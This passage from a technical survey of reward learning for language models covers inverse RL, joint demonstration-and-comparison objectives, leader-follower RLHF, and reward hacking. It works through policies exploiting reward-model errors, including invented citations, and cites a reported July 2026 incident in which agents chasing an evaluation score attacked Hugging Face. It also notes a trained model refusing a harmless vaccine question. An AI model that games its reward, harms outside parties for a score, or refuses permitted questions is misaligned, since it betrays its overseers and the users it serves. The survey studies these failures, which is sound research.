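| Gemma 3 4B | 54.7% | 58.9% | 48.1% | 5.32 | 5.47 | 5.54 |

DPR beat SFT on all four models, by moderate margins. A variant that gave the whole reward at the end of the response instead of token by token beat SFT on all but Mistral. When the checkpoint wasn't subtracted, every model did worse than SFT on Arena-Hard. The benefit therefore depends on the subtraction, which doesn't follow from the equivalence between SFT and IQ-Learn.

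A separate theorem in *Beyond Imitation* bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, which would justify training on a reward taken from a reasonably good SFT model. But that theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, while the equivalence proof assumes no such penalty. The two results therefore don't combine into a guarantee for this method, and the case for it rests on the experiments.

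### PARED's small reward

Wiliński and colleagues collected demonstrations from GPT-5.1 for HH-RLHF prompts, with separate answers for adults and children. PARED fits one small classifier per audience to distinguish these demonstrations from the policy's responses. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that a response came from GPT-5.1. The classifier is refitted as the policy changes.

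The table shows each trained policy's win rate against the original instruction-tuned model. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair of responses in both orders, and the win rates exclude pairs where its verdict changed with the order.

| Policy and data | SFT | PARED without SFT | PARED after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HH-RLHF, 4,000 demonstrations | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HH-RLHF, 500 demonstrations | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
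| Gemma 3 4B, HH-RLHF, 4,000 demonstrations | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, UltraFeedback, 4,000 demonstrations | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

PARED after SFT beats SFT alone in every row. With 4,000 HH-RLHF demonstrations on Qwen, the 95% intervals are 83.0–88.2% for PARED after SFT and 75.7–81.9% for SFT alone, so the gain is unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts used for judging. But DPO after SFT, with demonstrations as the preferred responses and the model's earlier responses as the rejected ones, reached 82.0%, achieving about 44% of PARED's gain over SFT without a separate reward model.

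The reward also does not come entirely from demonstrations, because two of its features are another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. To check their influence, Wiliński and colleagues trained policies directly on the average of the two scores. On Qwen after SFT, this gave 73.8%, below SFT alone, so the demonstrations contributed something useful about how to combine the features. On Gemma, however, averaging the scores gave 75.9%, well above the 61.8% from PARED, which learns its reward from demonstrations.

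The choice of features matters at least as much as the choice of method. Removing length from the features raised PARED without SFT from 72.1% to 84.6% on the main Qwen task, and starting from the SFT model gave no further gain. With length included and the classifier frozen, the policy that started from SFT increased its average response length from 574 to 1,480 tokens and won only 58.1% of comparisons. Refitting the classifier kept responses near 648 tokens.

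It is doubtful that closer imitation caused the improvement after SFT. In the reported runs that started from an SFT model, the judge preferred the responses produced after PARED training. But by PARED's own measure, the distribution of the eight features, those responses were less like the expert's demonstrations than the SFT model's were.

A separate test, without any policy training, used the reward to pick the best of 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B. The chosen response beat a random alternative in 58.2% of comparisons. This is a modest gain for a classifier that separated demonstrations from model responses quite well. Ranking responses from the same model is a different task, and Sun and van der Schaar had tried to avoid the difficulty this difference creates.

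These recent experiments all use policies of 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained mostly on demonstrations from other language models, and rely on AI judges to compare the results. A judge may share the teacher model's preferences or favour longer answers, and swapping the order of two responses doesn't correct for either bias. The results support reinforcement learning after SFT as a way to raise such a judge's scores, but they don't show that IRL recovers more of what a human expert wanted, because most of the demonstrations didn't come from human experts and no human compared the results.

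### One reward for demonstrations and comparisons

Developers often have both demonstrations and comparisons from humans. In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly*, Li and colleagues combine the two in a joint objective called *Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback* (AIHF), which adds $w$ times the log-likelihood of the demonstrations to the log-likelihood of the comparisons, where $w$ is a weight.

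The algorithm alternates between the two levels. It first improves the policy on the current reward, for example with PPO. It then draws a demonstration $y^E$ and a response $y'$ from the policy, along with a recorded comparison on a prompt $\tilde x$, and moves the reward parameters in the direction

$$w\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y^E)-\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big]+\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(\tilde x,y_w)-\nabla_\phi r_\phi(\tilde x,y_l)\big],$$

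where $\Delta=r_\phi(\tilde x,y_w)-r_\phi(\tilde x,y_l)$. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong verdict. A comparison that it already predicts with 99% confidence therefore has almost no effect. The demonstration part has no such factor. Li and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the average squared gradient over $K$ iterations shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, as it does for IRL alone.

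Several familiar methods are special cases of AIHF. With $w=0$, the levels separate and AIHF becomes RLHF; without comparisons, it becomes IRL. Replacing the reward with its optimal policy and dropping the lower level gives the SFT loss plus the DPO loss, which others call *Regularized Preference Optimization*. If the demonstration part instead treats the expert's response as preferred to the model's, the same replacement gives a SPIN-like loss plus the DPO loss.

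Li and colleagues argue that fitting demonstrations and comparisons together is more robust than using them in sequence. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and the experts give A in 600 of 1,000 demonstrations. In RLHF, SFT first learns the 60% probability, and the reward learned from the comparisons then shifts it. AIHF with a uniform reference policy and $w$ matched to the size of the datasets pools the counts from both datasets.

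| Comparisons that A wins | Probability of A after SFT and RLHF | Probability of A with AIHF |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 39% | 60% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 39% | 45% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 69% | 60% |

With only ten comparisons, AIHF is the safer method. If people preferred A 60% of the time, A would win three or fewer of ten comparisons about 5% of the time, and RLHF would give that chance result as much weight as a result from 1,000 comparisons. A developer using RLHF could reduce this problem with a larger KL penalty when data are scarce.

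With 1,000 comparisons, pooling is less clearly better. If annotators reliably prefer B, they may be correcting a habit of the experts, and AIHF then keeps more of that habit than RLHF does. When the two sources agree, RLHF makes the policy favour A more strongly than either source does, while AIHF reproduces the 60%. Averaging reduces noise, but comparisons are often useful because they help a model surpass its demonstrations.

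The robot experiments of Li and colleagues suit AIHF particularly well because the demonstrations came from strong policies and the comparisons from weaker ones. In the Hopper task, the demonstrations scored 3,560 on average and the preferred trajectories 3,025. RLHF failed to improve on a policy trained by imitation, while AIHF reached higher scores from a random start. Good demonstrations can therefore compensate for poor comparisons, but the results don't establish that AIHF is better when the comparisons are the stronger source.

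For language, they trained Pythia policies with 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. AIHF eventually scored higher than RLHF at each size and stayed closer to the starting model, but the scores came from another reward model. They also reported better results than several rivals with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on six academic benchmarks. The RLHF baseline in that comparison was Zephyr-7B-beta, which its developers trained with DPO, so the result doesn't establish an advantage over RLHF with PPO at that size.

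Zeng and colleagues compared reward models more directly, training one on UltraFeedback comparisons alone and another on the same comparisons plus pairs made from UltraChat demonstrations. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench. The chat score for AIHF is calculated from its average and the other three scores.

| Reward model | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
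| Comparisons only | 95.1% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.15% |
| AIHF | 94.4% | 55.4% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 72.63% |

The average rises by only 1.5 percentage points, entirely because of a 7.5-point gain in reasoning. Both chat scores fall slightly, even though UltraChat consists of dialogues. Zeng and colleagues give no margin of error, so the smaller changes may be noise.

This test also has little to do with the two-level structure. The losing responses in the demonstration pairs came from the starting model, and the reward model trained on these pairs as a fixed dataset, so no later policy affected the data. The AIHF reward model could also learn from many more pairs, since the version of UltraChat used in these experiments has about 208,000 demonstrations, while UltraFeedback has about 61,000 comparisons. The improvement is therefore evidence that demonstrations can be useful extra data for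 a reward model, and a developer can use them this way in ordinary RLHF without solving a coupled problem.

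## When the policy exploits the reward model

Adding demonstrations to the comparisons can make a reward model more accurate on average, but the policy can still exploit its remaining errors. Training raises the probability of whatever scores highest, including responses that score highly by mistake. This is reward hacking, and it can happen even when the lower-level problem is solved correctly. The designer has committed to a reward that contains an error, and the policy is the best response to that reward. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, compares the policy to a contractor who exploits a badly written contract.

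### How one overrated response takes over

Suppose a prompt has a good response, an ordinary one and a flawed one, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the flawed one a score of 4. The reference policy almost never generates the flawed response. The table shows the optimal policy under the KL penalty.

| β | Good | Ordinary | Flawed | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
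|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 53% | 46% | 1% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 0.6 | 65% | 29% | 6% | 1.83 | 1.59 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 2% | 71% | 3.39 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Lowering $\beta$ helps at first, because the policy moves from the ordinary response to the good one. Below about 0.6, the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising, so a designer who tracked only the learned reward would miss the decline. Leo Gao and colleagues found this pattern in language models in 2023.

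The flawed response overtakes the good one when $\beta$ drops below $2/\log 300\approx0.35$, where 2 is its lead in the learned reward and 300 is how many times rarer it is under the reference policy. Rarity offers little protection because it enters the threshold only through a logarithm. If the flawed response were another thousand times rarer, the threshold would fall only to 0.16.

Garrido-Merchán describes $\beta$ as part of the designer's commitment, since it limits how far the policy can move to exploit an error. The right value depends on the size of errors the designer hasn't found yet, so the designer can't calculate it in advance.

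The same problem arises without a learned reward. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents pursuing a high score in an internal evaluation ended up attacking the company Hugging Face. The score was a poor substitute for what the evaluators wanted to measure.

### What judging the policy can and can't correct

Under the two-level view, one remedy is to judge a reward by the policy it produces. A thousand comparisons between responses from the reference policy would contain the flawed response about twice. But the policy trained at $\beta=0.3$ produces it 71% of the time, so anyone who reads its output will notice. If the designer then corrects the flawed response's score to 0 and retrains, the policy gives the good response 92% of the time and its average true reward rises to 1.92.

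As before, the designer also has to choose the pairs well, because at $\beta=0.1$ only about one in 800,000 pairs of the policy's own responses would contain both a flawed response and a sound one. If one response in each pair comes from the reference policy instead, nearly every pair contains both.

No choice of pairs helps if the people judging them make the same mistake as the reward model. Suppose the flaw is a convincing invented citation, and annotators prefer the response containing it to the good one 88% of the time. A reward model that scores the flawed response 2 higher then fits their judgements correctly. A designer who maximises the annotators' approval will choose a policy that invents citations, and a more exact hypergradient will only speed this up. Correcting the mistake requires better feedback, for example from someone who looks up the citation.

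### When the policy leads

So far the designer has moved first. In repeated RLHF the roles can also be reversed, so that the policy leads and the reward model follows by retraining:

$$\max_\theta\;J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi\;L(\theta,\phi).$$

$J$ is the usual KL-penalised reward, and $L$ is the reward model's loss on data from the policy. According to Gauthier and colleagues, Jacob Makar-Limanov and colleagues introduced this order, with the policy as leader, in 2024 and solved the problem with nested gradient steps. Xu Chu and colleagues (2025) also make the policy the leader, but their follower is an adversarial distribution of preferences rather than a reward model.

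A constructed example shows why it can matter that the policy anticipates retraining. A policy chooses the length of its answers, $y$, in hundreds of words. People give an answer a score of $U(y)=10\,e^{-0.3(y-2)^2}$, which is highest at 200 words. The reward model predicts a score of $wy$, where $w$ is its only parameter. The policy maximises $wy-0.1y^2$, where the second term stands in for the KL penalty, so it chooses $y=5w$.

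If the developer updates $w$ in small steps on the policy's current answers, training settles on answers of about 396 words. The reward model predicts a score of 3.1 at that length, which is exactly what people give. But it also predicts that longer answers would score higher, when people would score them lower.

Training would move the policy away from this point if the gradient included the effect of retraining the reward model. A reward model refitted to answers of length $y$ has $w=U(y)/y$, so its prediction at that length is $U(y)$, the score people give. This score is highest at about 194 words. At 396 words, the ordinary policy gradient is zero, while the gradient that includes retraining is −4.5 per hundred words.

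Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear reward model with many features. Under small reward-model updates and exact policy responses, the reward weights never change direction, and the policy overshoots the best point in that direction.

Anticipation works well in the length example because the refitted reward model has no error on the policy's own answers. More generally, a least-squares fit with a free constant always matches the average score of its training data. If all the data come from the current policy, raising the average predicted score after retraining therefore means raising the average true score. Training on comparisons gives no such guarantee, because comparisons don't determine the reward's absolute level.

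### The steering term

To find the part of the gradient that ordinary training omits, Gauthier and colleagues use *influence functions*, a tool from statistics. The influence of a response is the change in the reward model's parameters when the response gets slightly more weight in retraining:

$$\mathcal I(x,y)=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\,\ell(x,y;\phi^*),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on that response and $H$ is the Hessian of the whole loss. The leading policy then behaves as if its reward were

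$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_{\phi^*}(x,y)+\big\langle\bar g,\,\mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the reward over the policy's responses. The second term estimates how much training on this response would raise the scores of everything the policy currently writes.

The exact term is too expensive for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues simplify it. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, consider only the effect of a response on its own score, and use the current parameters instead of fully refitted ones. With a squared-error loss, the correction becomes

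$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\|^2,$$

where $U$ is the true reward. Nobody knows $U$ in practice, so they also propose a *lookahead* version based on the change in a response's score between the last two reward models. If retraining has just lowered the score, the response was probably overrated, and the correction lowers it further. They call the whole approach *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO).

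### Testing the correction

Gauthier and colleagues call the feedback loop between exploitation and retraining *alignment collapse*. In their first simulation, the policy chooses 50 numbers, of which only three affect the true reward. With a linear reward model, the policy increasingly exploited the other 47 under ordinary training, while FPO came close to the true optimum.

However, this version of FPO had access to the true reward, $U$. With the simulation's settings, the learned reward plus the correction equals $1.2\,U-0.2\,r$ at the optimum, so the policy was mostly maximising the true reward. The main neural-network simulation also used the version with access to $U$. Both simulations show that the correction is in the right direction when the true reward is available, but a developer needs a correction that works without it.

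In their tests of ordinary training, widening the reward model's two layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping the whole history of training data also brought ordinary training close to the optimum, although enlarging a buffer of recent data from 1 to 500 samples didn't reliably help. These results make sense because retraining with correct labels should repair an exploited error unless the reward model can't represent the correction or later forgets it. Wolf and colleagues' success with pooled comparisons fits this explanation.

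In the language-model experiment, ordinary training chose the best of eight responses according to the reward model, and FPO added its correction before choosing. The lookahead estimate was informative, as it had the same sign as the true error in 93% of cases, and it changed the chosen response in 45% of iterations. But the lookahead version's small advantage over ordinary training comes from a single training run per method, and its p-value is 0.029 in a one-sided test and 0.057 in a two-sided test.

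The simulated annotator was a frozen copy of the starting model and preferred responses to which that model gave a high probability per token, so the version of FPO with access to these preferences may have won partly by staying close to the starting model. Gauthier and colleagues compared the trained models only with each other, so we don't know whether any of them improved on the starting model. The version with access to the preferences also gave some needlessly cautious answers. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, it declined to answer, while the model from ordinary training correctly replied that none do.

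### Two policies taking turns

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use a leader and a follower for a different purpose. Both players are policies, and neither trains a reward model. The leader $\pi$ writes a response $y$, and the follower $\omega$ reads it and writes another, $y'$, that people should prefer:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_\omega\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x),\;y'\sim\omega(\cdot|x,y)}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

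Each policy also has its own KL penalty. The preference probability $P$ comes from a model that compares two responses directly, so it can represent cyclic preferences.

Suppose 45% of people rank three responses A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 70% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. Without KL penalties, the leader always gives A, because A's lowest win rate is 45% (against C), while B's is 30% (against A) and C's is 25% (against B). The follower replies with C. The Nash policy gives A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%.

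The difference arises because the follower sees the actual response. If the follower knew only the leader's probabilities, the leader would do best by playing the Nash policy, since one player's gain is the other's loss. Randomising can even help the leader when the players' interests differ. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a leader raises its payoff from 2 to 3.5 by visibly committing to a coin flip between two actions, but it gains nothing by randomising if the follower sees the result of the flip.

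Pásztor and colleagues argue that the follower also helps a user who rejects the first answer. With three equally common rankings, two independent draws from the Nash policy include the user's favourite 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. With a leader and follower, the figures are 67% and 100%. Any method that never repeated an answer would match them, so this example doesn't show the value of training a follower.

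In the experiments, a single half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model acted as both leader and follower. As the follower, it was instructed to improve the previous answer. The leader's responses scored about the same as those of a Nash-trained model, and the follower's beat the leader's 60.5% of the time. Training the follower mattered, because asking the original model to improve the trained leader's answers made them worse, with a score of 36%. These scores are weak evidence against reward hacking because they came from a preference model similar to the one used to train the policies.

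An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had mixed results on outside benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges responses, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.8% after SFT to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, the leader rose from 67.5% to 71.7%, but the follower's revisions scored only 61.9%. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the follower's longer prompt may explain the lower score, since the SFT model scored 59.9% in the same role.

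Removing the scalar reward solves the problem of cycles, but the policies still have an incentive to exploit errors because they train against a learned model of human preferences. Pásztor and colleagues list the reliance on an accurate preference model as a key limitation.

### Searching for the errors

Formenti and colleagues use this exploitation to find comparisons that a preference model gets wrong, so that people can label them. The correct answers aren't available during the policies' training, so they train five preference models on different prompts and measure the variance of the models' predictions instead. The follower policy is given the leader policy's response and is trained to write one that makes the five models disagree, while the leader is trained to write responses that keep this disagreement small.

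The leader keeps the search from becoming too narrow. A follower trained against a fixed leader could exploit quirks in that leader's responses. In a separate test, such a follower followed instructions less well than one whose leader also learned.

Disagreement within the ensemble is a useful but imperfect warning. On held-out data labelled by a language model, the ensemble's average prediction was right 92.0% of the time for the 10% of comparisons with the least disagreement, and 59.4% for the 10% with the most. Formenti and colleagues then compared trained and untrained pairs of policies. They set a disagreement threshold that 10% of the untrained pair's comparisons exceeded, and flagged any comparison above it.

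| | Untrained policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons flagged | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Comparisons both flagged and wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Share of flagged comparisons that are wrong | about 44% | 29.7% |
| Share of all comparisons that are wrong | 34.3% | 19.4% |

The trained policies produce more than twice as many flagged errors per comparison generated, but they need more human labels per error. This weakens the practical case for them, because labels usually cost more than generated text. To find 100 errors, a developer using the trained policies would generate about 1,040 comparisons and have people label 337 of them. With the untrained policies, the developer would generate about 2,270 but need only 227 labels, because 44% of the labelled comparisons would be errors, as follows from the first two rows. The trained policies may still find errors that ordinary sampling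 would miss, but these figures don't test that. Formenti and colleagues also haven't yet shown that correcting the errors makes a preference model harder to exploit.

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all five models share. If annotators consistently prefer invented citations, every model will learn the same preference and the variance will be low.

### Which order fits which schedule

The training schedule determines which player reacts to the other. Garrido-Merchán treats the slowly changing player as the leader and the quickly changing one as the follower, because the follower has time to reach its best response before the leader moves again.

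| Schedule | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward fixed until the policy is nearly optimal, then revise it | Reward designer | Policy |
| Refit the reward model almost fully after each small policy update | Policy | Reward model |
| Train two policies, with the one that sees the other's response learning faster | First policy | Second policy |
| Update both players at similar speeds | Neither | Neither |
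| Train each player fully in turn, treating the other as fixed | Neither | Neither |

Formenti and colleagues prove that two policies converge if the follower learns faster than the leader, both policies are tables of probabilities, and both have KL penalties. The condition on speed is $\eta_L\tau_L<\eta_F\tau_F\le1$, where $\eta$ is a player's step size and $\tau$ its penalty weight. The leader's update evaluates each response using the follower's current reply, which would be out of date if the follower learned slowly. Their theorem covers the final policies, whereas the guarantee for the algorithm of Pásztor and colleagues covers only an average over training.

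A good leader's gradient has to include its effect on the follower, so moving slowly isn't enough. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with two players who control $x$ and $y$, where one tries to raise $xy$ and the other to lower it. They start 0.707 from the equilibrium. If both follow ordinary gradients, they spiral out to 0.907 in fifty steps, but if the first player anticipates the second's next step, they move in to 0.502.

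Repeated RLHF often resembles the last row of the table, with a long policy run, a new reward model and another long run. The lookahead correction fits this schedule poorly because its derivation assumes a single small update to the reward model on the same response. Two reward models trained months apart may differ for many reasons unrelated to whether the first one overrated that response.
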